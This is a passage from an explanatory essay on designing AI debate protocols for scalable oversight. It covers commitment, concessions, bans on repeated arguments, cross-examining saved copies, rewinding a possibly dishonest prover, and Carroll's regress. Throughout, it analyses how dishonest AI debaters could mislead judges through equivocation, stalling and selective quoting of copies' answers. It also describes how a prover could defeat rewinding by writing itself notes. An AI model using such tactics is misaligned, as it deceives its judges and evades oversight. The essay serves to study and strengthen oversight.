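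A real training run can't use this rule, because nobody knows in advance which debater is dishonest. Picking a debater at random to choose would treat both sides equally, but a dishonest debater would still make some of the choices.

### A debate about the primes up to 20

There are eight primes up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. In the *Writeup*'s example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight.

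To reach nine, the dishonest debater has to count an extra prime somewhere. It says there are five primes up to 10, which leaves four from 11 to 20. The second count is correct, so the honest debater objects only to the first and says there are four primes up to 10. If the dishonest debater concedes this, its counts add up to eight, so it challenges the objection instead, and the second round is about the numbers up to 10.

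The dishonest debater now relies on the ambiguous word "between", claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. In cross-examination, it has agreed that the second range excludes 5. The honest debater objects that this range contains only one prime, and the dishonest debater challenges this too.

| Round | Claim | Objection | Numbers in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight | 1 to 20 |
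| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one | 6 to 10 |

The third round ends at a leaf claim. The judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and declares the honest debater the winner of the whole debate.

The judge never checked the other 15 numbers. If there were five primes from 11 to 20, the total of nine would have been right, and the judge would have rejected a true answer. But the debater who claimed nine could then have said there were four primes in the lower half and five in the upper, and the other debater would have had nothing to object to. The judge can leave part of an argument unchecked if the debater who made it had a strong incentive to get that part right.

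The result would be the same if the dishonest debater moved the debate to a different claim. Suppose the honest debater had supported its total by saying that 2 is the only even prime and that there are seven odd primes up to 20. The dishonest debater could object that there are eight odd ones and pick this objection for the next round. The honest debater's correct objection about the numbers up to 10 would then be dropped. But the new dispute would also end at a number that isn't prime, perhaps 9 or 15, and the honest debater would win there.

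### What the judge should make of a concession

A debate can end before the depth limit reaches zero if neither side has challenged any objection. Under the rules, the judge should then assume that each conceded objection would probably have convinced the judge if the debaters had argued about it, and that there are no obvious objections to the other claims that the judge would probably have accepted. The reasoning is that a debater who could have defended its claim or attacked another one would have done so.

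Barnes and Christiano were fairly sure this instruction was not quite right. If the dishonest debater currently has a 10% chance of winning the debate, it gains from any objection it has a better than 10% chance of winning. An objection with a 20% chance is therefore still worth making.

If the honest debater challenges that objection and it becomes the subject of the next round, the debater's chance of winning falls from 90% to 80%. If the debater concedes, the drop depends on how much the judge holds the concession against it. Suppose its chance falls only to 85%. It should then concede, even though it would probably have won the argument about the objection. The judge, following the instruction, would assume that it would probably have lost that argument.

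If the judge takes the instruction seriously, and a concession leaves the honest debater with only a 70% chance of winning, the debater should challenge. Debaters will then concede only the objections they are likely to lose. This makes the instruction circular, because judges are supposed to treat a concession according to what it means, and that depends on how they treat it. The *Writeup* leaves this problem open.

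The absence of an objection is even harder to interpret. A debater may not have objected because it reached its character limit. An honest debater with a 90% chance of winning also has a reason to withhold a valid objection that it would win only 80% of the time, because its opponent could challenge that objection and make the whole debate depend on it. A false claim can therefore go unopposed even when the honest debater knows it is false.

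When the depth limit has reached zero, the debaters can no longer challenge objections, so an unanswered objection isn't a concession. The judge must decide which side seems right. Demski asked other researchers the general question in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), and Christiano begins his answer with the same situation, saying that the judge should make a best guess if the time limit is zero.

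Under the rules, the judge also assumes that one of the debaters is completely honest. This makes judging much simpler, because a judge who catches one debater in a lie can declare the other the winner without weighing two long arguments against each other. The assumption may well be false, especially early in training, when both debaters may be lying. Barnes and Christiano argue that honesty is still the best strategy if judges prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, no matter how they decide between two liars.

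Allowing one challenge per round could still make honesty harder to learn. If judges reliably reward only complete honesty, a debater that tells nine lies instead of ten may gain nothing. A commenter on the *Writeup* thought debaters would get some reward for improving, because when both lie, the more blatant liar will usually get caught first. But this depends on how strict the judges are, since a debater who is about to get caught will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

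### Why debaters have to commit in advance

When a debate follows one challenge per round, the judge can learn something about the whole argument only if the argument stays the same while the opponent looks for a flaw. Barnes told Filan that one debater has a tree of claims in mind and the other searches it for a faulty leaf.

Suppose the debater that claims nine primes doesn't have to commit to how many are in each half. If its opponent asks about the numbers up to 10, it says there are four, so the other five must be above 10. If its opponent asks about the numbers from 11 to 20, it says there are four there and five below. Each answer is true for the half the opponent asked about. The error is always in the other half, so no single line of questioning will reach it.

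The 2018 digit game shows how much difference commitment can make. Irving and colleagues also ran it with four pixels. When the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance, it won if the judge believed any false digit, so it could change its lie during the game.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the lie can change | Honest wins if the lie is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
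| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater won more often with four pixels against a fixed lie than with six against a lie that could change. If the liar has said the digit is an 8, the honest debater can look for the pixels that best distinguish the true digit from an 8. If the liar hasn't committed to a digit, the honest debater's two or three pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits, and the liar can abandon a digit as soon as the evidence counts against it.

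The researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked, so a bad choice of digit doesn't explain why the liar had a smaller advantage with a fixed lie.

Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving last, since a committed debater can't change its claim in response to its opponent's moves. In the four-pixel game without commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. With commitment, it won 86.7% of the time when it moved second and 83.8% when it moved first.

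The percentages are a poor guide to debates in language, where debaters can lie about the evidence, but the experiment shows that limiting what debaters can say can exclude a valid objection. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, and most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have shown that a digit wasn't an 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules didn't allow it.

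The physics rules commit both sides to their claims by making them write the claims down before either can object. This commitment covers only one round at a time, because a debater writes its supporting claims for the next round after it learns which statement is under attack. Knowing this doesn't help a debater much in defending a false count, which stays false however it divides the numbers, but a debater defending a vague claim can choose whichever reading is easiest to defend.

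### What happens to the other objections

When the debaters pursue one objection, they drop all the others, including any that were right. Irving and colleagues accept this because one flaw should be enough to lose the debate. They contrast this standard with competitive debating, where judges penalise a team for leaving any opposing argument unanswered. That convention favours debaters who make as many arguments as possible. If one flaw is enough to lose, each additional false claim instead gives the opponent another flaw to challenge.

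Judges may find it unnatural to rule against a debater because of one misleading point. Irving and colleagues imagine that Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may still want to side with Bob because of the first point, so Irving and colleagues suggest that judges may need an explicit instruction not to.

Dropping the other objections is harmless if the honest debater is right about every challenged objection and can show this to the judge. Both conditions hold in the primes debate. Any one false number is enough to refute the total, so it doesn't matter which one the judge examines.

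Allowing one challenge per round is more of a problem when an argument consists of several pieces of weak evidence. Suppose the honest debater argues that it rained last night because the pavement, the car and the garden chairs are all wet. At first, the judge thought rain and no rain equally likely. Each clue is three times as likely if it rained, and the clues are independent, so together they make the odds of rain 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. The opponent then shows that a street cleaner wet the pavement. The other two clues still make the odds 9 to 1, or 90%. The objection is right, but it probably still rained, so it would be a mistake to let the whole debate depend on the pavement.

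The honest debater can avoid this by conceding. The objection then becomes part of its argument, and the debater can still rely on the car and the chairs. This is the main benefit of concessions and a reason not to punish them heavily. If a judge treats every concession as a sign that the argument has failed, the honest debater may have to defend a minor mistake instead of admitting it.

For arguments of this kind, Irving and colleagues also suggest having debaters say how confident they are in each point. If the honest debater says that the wet pavement is only weak evidence, the opponent has to show that even this is overconfident, not just that the pavement could have got wet some other way. Irving and colleagues add that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this would need testing.

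The choice of objection can also matter because the judge makes errors. Suppose a round has six challenged objections, and each has an independent 5% chance of leading to a leaf claim that the judge will get wrong. If the next objection is picked at random, the honest debater faces a 5% risk. But there is a 26% chance that at least one of the six leads to such a claim, and a dishonest debater who knows the judge well can pick it. Allowing fewer objections reduces that risk but gives the honest debater less room to raise its own. A designer could instead allow a second challenge with a penalty, so that debaters ask for one only when they expect it to help.

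Over time, the judges in the OpenAI experiments saw less of the dropped material. Under the 2019 rules, they received the transcript of every round and were told to concentrate on the last. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes described a version in which judges had five minutes to judge the final round. She was looking for people who knew physics, were good at deception, and believed they could beat the team's trained honest debaters. The team expected the honest side to win if it understood why its answer was right and had practised its strategy a little. Volunteers for the honest side needed more time, ideally at least five hours a week for two months.

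## Telling a repeated question from a new one

A limit of one challenge per round still lets a debater ask the same question every round. Banning repeats would prevent this, but it can also change who wins, even if both debaters play perfectly, and the winner depends on which side the ban applies to.

Formal argument games show this clearly. In these games every argument is an item on a fixed list, so nobody can disguise a repeat.

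### Who may not repeat

Suppose a painting disappears from a museum and the two guards on duty, Anna and Ben, accuse each other of lying. Argument A is that Anna is honest and says Ben lies, so nobody should believe Ben. Argument B is the same with the names swapped. There is no other evidence. The defender puts forward A, and the players then take turns. Each move must attack the other side's last argument, and a player with no move left loses.

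| Who may not repeat | Moves | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, B, A, B, and so on forever | Nobody |
| The attacker | A, B, A | The defender |
| The defender | A, B | The attacker |
| Both | A, B | The attacker |

Suppose the defender starts with A and the attacker answers with B. If only the attacker may not repeat an argument, the defender can answer B with A again, and the attacker has no reply left. If only the defender may not repeat one, it loses, because it has already used A, its only reply to B. The same happens if the defender starts with B. So either guard's story can win when the ban applies only to the attacker, but neither can when it applies only to the defender.

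Modgil and Caminada (2009), in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, match each ban to a standard for accepting arguments. A ban on the attacker gives the "credulous preferred" standard. An argument meets it if it belongs to some set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together answer every attack from outside. The largest such sets are called "preferred extensions". Vreeswijk and Prakken (2000), in *Credulous and Sceptical Argument Games for Preferred Semantics*, designed some games that test whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension and others that test whether it belongs to all of them. In the example, A alone is one preferred extension and B alone is the other, so each argument belongs to one but not both.

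Banning the defender from repeating an argument gives the stricter "grounded" standard. Under this standard, we first accept every argument that nothing attacks and reject whatever those arguments attack. We then accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeat the process until nothing changes. In the example of the two guards, we can't accept any argument because something attacks each one. If camera footage showed that Ben had lied, the defender could answer B with the footage and win under either ban. Caminada and Podlaszewski, in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, show that an argument meets the grounded standard exactly when its proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent.

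When the defender repeats an argument in the guards' game, the reasoning is circular because it relies on Anna's honesty to dismiss Ben, who was questioning Anna's honesty. Modgil and Caminada explain that, under the grounded standard, a defence of an argument must appeal to something other than that argument. The ban on the defender repeating an argument therefore blocks the circular option in Agrippa's trilemma.

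The better standard depends on the question. In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, Prakken proposes a game that is strict about beliefs and lenient about choices. If the reasons for Alaska and Bali are evenly balanced, a protocol can harmlessly let a debater defend either one successfully. But a passport either arrives in time or doesn't, and a protocol that lets both answers win can't help determine which is true.

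In AI debate, each debater defends its own answer and attacks the other's, so a designer who wants to ban repeats for only one side must first decide which side has the burden of proof. Banning repeats for both sides makes the first speaker lose in the guards' game, even though the rule looks neutral.

### Why a ban ends the game

Banning just one player from repeating arguments is enough to end the game, as long as the list of arguments is finite. Suppose the list contains *n* arguments, the defender speaks first, and the players alternate. If the ban applies to the attacker, the attacker has at most *n* moves, so the game ends within 2*n* + 1 moves. If it applies to the defender instead, the limit is 2*n*. With 50 arguments, the limits are 101 and 100 moves.

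In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada presents the credulous game as a conversation and explains why the questioner shouldn't repeat a question, while the answerer may repeat an answer. The answerer has already dealt with a repeated question, but one answer may settle several different questions. Suppose a doctor is defending a prescription and cites Monday's blood test when a colleague asks about the patient's kidneys. If the colleague then asks about the liver, the doctor may have to cite the same test.

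The questioner in this game may also return to any earlier claim. Each claim can have several faults, and the questioner can raise only one at a time. A rule that treated a second question about the same claim as a repeat would therefore block valid objections.

A ban on repetition should also apply only when players repeat their own moves. Suppose a shopkeeper says a receipt is missing because the shop was closed on Monday, and later says there is extra cash because a customer paid on Monday. If an auditor objects that the shop was closed on Monday, the objection repeats the shopkeeper's words but exposes a contradiction. In Caminada's game, a questioner who can use the defender's earlier argument against the defender wins immediately.

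### Capping repeats instead of banning them

A designer could allow each player a fixed number of repeats. Dialogical logic, which the German philosophers Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed from the late 1950s, shows that such a cap can have drawbacks. It treats a logical proof as a game in which a defender states a thesis and an attacker challenges it. In a version that the logician Nicolas Clerbout studied, each player has a "repetition rank", the number of times the player may challenge the same statement or answer the same challenge.

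A short example needs only a few rules. The attacker challenges "X or Y" by asking which one, and the defender picks. A player challenges "not X" by stating X, and the other side can reply only by attacking X. A simple sentence is one without logical words such as "or" and "not". The defender may state a simple sentence only if the attacker has already stated it, and nobody can challenge one. A player who can't move loses.

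Now let the thesis be "A or not A", where A is a simple sentence such as "the train has left". In classical logic, this thesis is true whether or not A is true.

1. The defender states "A or not A".
2. The attacker asks which one.
3. The defender says "not A". It can't say "A", because the attacker hasn't said it yet.
4. The attacker challenges this by saying "A".
5. The defender answers the question from move 2 again, this time with "A".

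The attacker has no reply to move 5, so the defender wins. A cap of two allows this win, but under a cap of one the defender has already used its only answer and loses after move 4, even though the thesis is valid.

Mathematicians called intuitionists accept "A or not A" only if somebody can show which half is true, so they wouldn't mind this loss. But a cap of one also stops the defender from winning with a thesis intuitionists do accept, that "A or not A" can't be false. The attacker challenges this thesis by denying "A or not A". The defender then has to challenge the denial twice, once to make the attacker say "A" and once to use that statement.

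First-order logic adds statements about "all" and "some", but the attacker still never needs to repeat anything. If a thesis is invalid, there is some situation in which it is false, and the attacker can use that situation to choose what to ask at each step.

The defender may need to use the same statement many times. Suppose the attacker has granted that the first domino in a row falls, and that whenever a domino falls, the next one falls too. The defender must apply the second statement four times to show that the fifth domino falls, and 99 times to show that the hundredth does. Any fixed cap on repeats would therefore stop the defender from finishing a valid argument if the row were long enough.

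Every valid thesis has a finite proof, so some cap is high enough for each one. But no program can find a high enough cap for every thesis. If one could, a computer could check whether any given thesis was valid by searching all the games its cap allows. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for every thesis.

Capping the attacker's repeats therefore does no harm in the logical game, but in the guards' game it let both stories win. This is because the logical defender can rely only on simple sentences the attacker has stated. It could give its second answer because the attacker had just said "A". In the guards' game, the defender repeated A with nothing new to support it. This suggests allowing a repeat only if the other side has conceded something relevant since the last time, which would keep the useful repeats in the logical game and block the circular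 one.

### Recognising a repeat in ordinary language

Debates in ordinary language have no fixed list of arguments, so somebody has to decide which questions count as repeats. "How do you know it takes two weeks?" and "What is your evidence for the two-week figure?" are the same question in different words. "Did the passport office meet its estimate?" and "Did the passport office meet its estimate in July?" look alike, but the second could be decisive if the traveller is applying in July.

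The judge knows the context best but, as the free-text debates showed, easily loses track of old questions. Its errors also tend to compound. If it missed the point of an objection the first time, it will probably mistake a clearer version for a repeat.

A third AI model could compare each question with everything before it, using little compute. Suppose it lets through one reworded repeat in five and blocks one new objection in twenty. An honest debater who raises four new objections has a 19% chance of losing at least one. A debater who wants to stall needs about five rewordings to get one repeat through, which is easy if failed attempts carry no penalty. That debater could also learn during training which rewordings the third model misses. A stricter setting would block more repeats, but also more new objections.

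The third option is to number the claims and have debaters cite a number with each challenge. A computer can then detect exact repeats without interpreting anything. But a debater can get around this by restating an old claim so that it receives a new number. Two different objections to the same claim can also look like repeats. For example, the claim that a bus ride takes twenty minutes could be wrong because of the distance or the traffic.

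The rules in the *Writeup* already let a debater attach a number to a piece of text and later use the number in place of the text to save space. The judge can trust that the number stands for exactly those words. This prevents misquotation, but the same words can still mean different things in different rounds.

A debater needs a way to appeal if its question is wrongly blocked. The rules could let it state in one sentence what the question adds to the earlier one. The judge would read that sentence and the earlier answer, without searching the transcript. Debaters who are stalling would appeal too, so the rules would also have to limit appeals.

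### Asking copies the same question

A debater sometimes needs to repeat a question. Police question two suspects in separate rooms so that neither can adjust their story to fit the other's. An AI debater can be questioned in a similar way, because a computer can save the debater's state and run several copies from that point.

Under the OpenAI rules, a debater can cross-examine the opponent instead of making an argument. The debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters. The system then restores the opponent to its state just after it wrote that text, and this copy answers in up to 200 characters. As in the primes debate, the copy can't tailor its answer to a later attack.

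The debater may ask the question perhaps ten times, with a fresh copy each time, and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge reads only the quoted question and answer, so ten repeats take it no more time than one.

If the opponent's copies always give the same answer, the opponent has in effect committed to it. If they don't, the debater can show the judge two conflicting answers. The copies may also evade the question, for example by replying that a claim isn't really true or false. The debater can quote that reply if the opponent later relies on the claim. Barnes and Christiano hoped this would be enough, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination.

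### The iceberg's displacement

Cross-examination mainly targets equivocation, which is using one expression in two senses, as the dishonest debater did with "between". One physics debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and therefore displaces more water, making the tub overflow.

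To see where this goes wrong, suppose the iceberg consists of 1,000 ml of ice weighing 900 g, with a 200 ml air bubble below the waterline. To float, it has to displace 900 g of water, which is 900 ml, so 700 ml of ice and the 200 ml of air are below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 ml of it is below the waterline.

"The iceberg's displacement" rises from 700 to 900 ml if it means only the ice below the waterline, but stays at 900 ml if it includes the air. Either way, the water level stays the same and nothing spills.

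If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, its opponent says it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater accepts the increase but denies that the water will spill, its opponent says it meant everything below the waterline. Each reply sounds reasonable on its own because each round examines only one part of the argument.

The honest debater could tell the judge that its opponent had changed the meaning. According to the *Writeup*, this sometimes worked but wasn't reliable. The explanation had to cover two rounds and two meanings in very few characters, and the judge might not have understood displacement to begin with. "Displacement" could also mean the volume of submerged ice or the water that the ice's weight pushes aside, and "weight" had two meanings too, because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up very slightly.

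With cross-examination, the honest debater asks copies of its opponent, before attacking, whether the phrase covers both ice and air or only the ice. It then bases its next move on their most common answer.

If the opponent says that the term means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference that more submerged ice makes water spill. If the opponent says that it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If the opponent refuses to answer or rejects both options, the honest debater rewords the question to address the complaint. A ban on reworded questions would prevent this. If the reworded question also fails, the honest debater shows the judge the evasive answer.

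### How much cross-examination adds in theory

Barnes and Christiano claim that cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, though the proof may be too long for anyone to read. Most complexity theorists expect NEXP to be larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

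Suppose a short rule describes a map with 2^100 regions, and Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Nobody could read the whole colouring. If Alice is wrong, every three-colour colouring has matching neighbours somewhere. But when Bob asks for the colour of one region and then of its neighbour, Alice can choose the second colour to differ from the first.

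With cross-examination, Bob asks separate copies of Alice, saved at the start, about each of the two regions. If the copies answer from one fixed colouring, Bob can pick two neighbouring regions that share a colour and show the judge both answers. If they don't, he can show that the copies gave the same region two different colours.

The halving protocol has a similar problem when a program's memory is too large for the judge to read. The debater defending the result can describe the middle configuration only vaguely. One reading of the description may fit the first half of the computation and another the second half, so the opponent can't tell which half to attack. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask saved copies of the defending debater about any single bit of the configuration. When one step remains, the judge needs only the few bits that step uses.

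If the dishonest debater then changes one of those bits, its opponent asks the copies from the start about that bit. The argument requires only that a copy gives its usual answer more than half the time. The chance that this answer appears at least once in ten tries is then more than 99.9%.

This result also assumes that the honest debater can predict how its opponent's copies will answer. The *Writeup* justifies this by saying that the debaters are copies of each other and so have the same knowledge. But even identical models may have different knowledge if each has worked on its own side of the argument. Also, no real debater could search a map of 2^100 regions for a fault.

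### How debaters can abuse it

The freedom to choose which answer to show also helps dishonest debaters. Suppose an honest debater misreads a question 1% of the time. If its opponent asks ten copies of it the same question, there is about a 10% chance that at least one answers wrongly, and the opponent may show the judge only that answer. With a hundred copies, the chance is about 63%.

Asking fewer copies protects honest debaters, but it also makes liars harder to catch. If a liar gives one answer 80% of the time and a conflicting one 20% of the time, ten copies produce both answers in 89% of cases, and three copies in only 48%. A designer could show the judge how often each answer appeared, which would add only a few characters to the transcript. A nine-to-one split looks like a slip, while six-to-four looks like a debater who hasn't committed to either answer.

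Cross-examination is harder to test on people, because nobody can save a copy of a person. The OpenAI team's first substitute was backtracking. If a debater gives an unexpected answer about an earlier round, the debate returns to that round, the debater confirms the answer, and the debate continues from there. Once the two sides finish a debate without backtracking, each has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which has the same effect as a commitment.

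But a debater who is about to lose can prolong the debate forever by repeatedly claiming to be surprised. The rules relied on people to act in good faith. Barnes and Christiano thought this acceptable for a rule that only imitates saved copies, but it couldn't be part of a protocol for training. A cap on returns would stop the abuse, though it would sometimes leave an honest debater stuck with a surprising answer.

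The second substitute, which its designers hadn't tested, uses teams of two. One partner leaves the room. If the opposing team suspects that a debater has adjusted an answer, the absent partner returns, reads the debate only up to the earlier point, and answers the same question. The opposing team's own partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the partner who had left. If the guess is correct, the opposing team wins the debate.

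A commenter on the *Writeup* noticed that a random guess is right half the time. A team with a 20% chance of persuading the judge could therefore raise its chance of winning to 50% by challenging any answer. The commenter concluded that a baseless challenge must have almost no chance of success.

Another proposal was to ask yes-or-no questions and have a team lose if its two partners disagree. This removes the guessing, but it lets an opponent ask obscure trick questions on which two honest partners might disagree, such as a harder version of the puzzle about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. Dishonest partners could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing the question for one of them would expose this, unless they could tell which version was reversed.

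Barnes and Christiano also worried that training might never settle down, because a debater gains if its opponent can't predict its answers, but its own copies have to agree with each other. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They thought this game had no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides chose, at least one side would gain by switching.

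### Rewinding a single model

Cross-examination still relies on an honest debater to choose the right question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement for some computations. In its protocol, a much weaker verifier checks a claim made by a single powerful and possibly dishonest model, the prover. The verifier can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another, so the prover's answer to one question can't depend on the others.

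In the map example, Bob knew where the faulty pair of neighbours was. A verifier without Bob would have to pick pairs at random, and with 2^100 regions it would almost certainly never find a single fault. The protocol therefore spreads faults out:

1. The prover carries out the computation and encodes a complete record of it with an error-correcting code. Any two different records have encodings that differ in many places.
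2. The prover keeps the encoded record, and the verifier saves the prover's state at this point.
3. Whenever the verifier wants to read part of the encoding, it restores the saved state and asks for that part.
4. The verifier uses a small number of these answers to test whether the record follows the rules of the computation.

The computation may also consult a person or a database, which Guan and colleagues treat as a black box because nobody can check its inner workings. The code doesn't show whether the prover has reported the black box's answers correctly, so the verifier picks some of those answers at random and checks them by asking the black box directly.

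Random checks work only if a lie requires many false answers. The protocol therefore applies only to "robust" computations, whose result stays the same if up to a certain fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. If that fraction is 5%, a false result requires more than 5% of the answers to be false, and 36 random checks will miss all of them at most one time in six. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the computation.

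A review of hundreds of studies on caffeine may be robust in this sense, because misjudging a few of them probably won't change its conclusion. A decision to give a patient penicillin isn't robust if it depends on one note about swollen lips. An honest opponent could point the judge to that note, but a verifier checking records at random would probably miss it. Rewinding therefore can't replace debate when a single objection can decide the question.

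The protocol's first experiment used the digit classifier from the 2018 debate game as the black box. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether it classified most of them as a given digit. With about 67 million views, the verifier consulted the classifier about 80 times, and the chance of accepting a false result stayed below one in a trillion. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct calculation would have.

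The experiment shows that the method can require little work from the verifier, but the task was very easy. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the computation was robust. They also note that the verifier could have estimated the majority from about as many random views without any prover.

Questioning a second copy is a weaker substitute for rewinding. The verifier asks one copy all its questions, then asks a second copy one of those questions, chosen at random, and compares the two answers. Suppose there are 20 questions and rewinding would guarantee that the verifier rejects a false claim at least two times in three. With two copies, the guarantee falls to one time in thirty, because the verifier may not recheck the one answer that the first copy adjusted.

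Guan and colleagues show that, in theory, rewinding one prover is as powerful as questioning several provers who can't communicate. A classic theorem shows that several such provers can prove exactly the claims in NEXP, but it doesn't hold in general for computations that consult a black box. So a result about NEXP may have little bearing on protocols that depend on human judgment, and the new protocol needs robustness. The protocol also assumes that the black box always gives the same answer to the same question, which people don't always do.

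Rewinding fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore. A model that can write to a file or send a message could leave itself a note about the first question and read it before answering the second. This would also defeat cross-examination. So a protocol that uses saved copies has to restore or block everything a debater can write to. For an AI agent with internet access, that may be harder than saving the model itself.

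## Allowing objections to an inference step

A debater can get around a ban on repeated questions by accepting every sub-claim and asking why the conclusion follows. If the other side answers with a rule, the debater can accept that too and ask why the conclusion follows from the sub-claims and the rule together. Each further rule allows another new question, so the debater never runs out. Lewis Carroll wrote a dialogue about this tactic, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895).

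### The Tortoise's demand

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back with a notebook. The Tortoise dictates a small piece of Euclid's first proof:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as a reader who accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z follows from them, and to use logic to force it to accept Z.

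1. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, which is "if A and B are true, Z must be true". It agrees, once he has written C in the notebook.
2. Achilles says that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise remarks that this is another "if" statement, D, which somebody might fail to see. It accepts D as well, once he has written it down.
3. Achilles says that logic will now force it to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything logic tells it is worth writing down, and dictates E, "if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true".

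Some months later, Achilles and the Tortoise are still arguing. The Tortoise has accepted everything Achilles asked it to accept except the conclusion, Z. The notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

In their introduction to a collection on the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. The usual diagnosis is that Achilles keeps writing down a rule when he should be applying it. Adding "follow this recipe" to a recipe, even repeatedly, doesn't cook anything. Bertrand Russell made a similar point in 1903 by separating "if p, then q", which a person can accept without believing p, from "p, therefore q", which asserts both p and q.

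Two later philosophers applied the regress more widely. Peter Winch argued in 1958 that drawing an inference is something people learn to do and that no set of formulas can capture. He thought the same was true of human activities in general, since rules for applying the rules would need further rules. W. V. O. Quine used a version of the regress to argue against the view that logic is true by convention. The conventions would have to be general statements, because there are infinitely many logical truths. Getting from a general convention to a particular truth takes an inference, so applying the conventions already requires logic.

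On a dissenting reading, Achilles is to blame for agreeing to add C at all. C is unnecessary if Z follows from A and B, and false if it doesn't, and a false premise can't support anything. Achilles should have asked what the Tortoise found doubtful about C. On this reading the Tortoise also cheats, because it keeps changing the subject. Someone who doubts C is unsure about equal lengths, but someone who doubts D is unsure what "if" means, and a person with the first problem would rarely have the second.

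The dissenting reading is probably more useful to the designer of a debate protocol. It suggests requiring objectors to say what is wrong with the particular step, which an honest objector can do and the Tortoise can't.

### Attacking a link and attacking a conclusion

Suppose a trial of patients under 65 gave 200 of them a new drug and 200 a placebo. Within a month, 140 of those on the drug recovered, compared with 100 of those on the placebo. Alice cites the trial to recommend the drug for an 80-year-old patient. Bob accepts all the figures but objects that the standard dose could build up to a harmful level in this patient, because the kidneys remove the drug from the blood and usually work less well at 80.

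A Tortoise in Bob's place would ask why a trial's results should apply to anyone outside it. It could ask the same question about a patient of 40, or about any other trial. Bob's objection is specific to this case, because it would lose its force if the patient were 40. As a rough test, a judge can ask whether an objection would work just as well against a step that everybody accepts.

The test needs some care because good objections can also be very general. "The two things may just have a common cause" applies to thousands of arguments and is often right. A debater passes the test by saying that ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather, but not by only repeating the general warning.

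Bob's objection is what the philosopher John Pollock called an "undercutting defeater". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguished undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the usual way, from "rebutting defeaters", which give a reason to believe the conclusion is false. Bob hasn't shown that the drug would harm the patient, or even that it wouldn't help her. Similarly, if a wall looks red, a person may presume that it is red. A receipt for white paint rebuts this presumption. Learning that all the lamps in the room are red undercuts it, though the wall could still be red.

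In the drug case, a second trial in which patients over 75 did worse on the drug would rebut Alice's conclusion, while Bob's point about kidneys only undercuts her inference from the first trial. Suppose the judge initially gave the drug a 50% chance of suiting the patient, and the first trial raised this to 80%. If Bob shows that the trial has no bearing on this patient, the judge should go back to 50%. Dropping to 20% would be a mistake, because Bob has removed a reason to think the drug suits her without giving any reason to think it doesn't.

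A protocol makes the same mistake if its rules require an objector to defend the opposite conclusion. Bob would then have to claim that the drug is bad for her, which he doesn't know, so an honest Bob would have to stay silent. The OpenAI rules avoid this because the judge only compares the claim with and without the objection. Bob can win that comparison while leaving open whether she should take the drug.

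### A rule fixed before the debate

The simplest way to stop the Tortoise is to agree on the rules of inference beforehand. An aggregator is an agreed rule that computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its sub-claims, such as "all must be true" or "a majority must be true". In the prime count the aggregator was addition, and in the halving protocol it was the program. The judge applies the aggregator, and a debater whose step breaks it loses at once.

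Brown-Cohen and Irving take this approach in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. They model an AI system as carrying out a computation in which people can judge each step. They hope debate protocols will eventually play the role in AI training that cryptographic protocols play in computer security. Cryptographers state their assumptions and prove what follows from them, and doing the same for debate requires specifying in advance what counts as a correct step.

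Fixing the rule outside the debate stops the regress completely, because nobody can ask for a reason to follow it, but it also prevents anyone from raising a valid objection to it. In the drug case, the designer might adopt the rule "apply a trial only to patients who could have joined it". Alice then loses immediately, since the trial took nobody over 65. She loses even if the drug works the same way at every age and the patient's kidneys are excellent.

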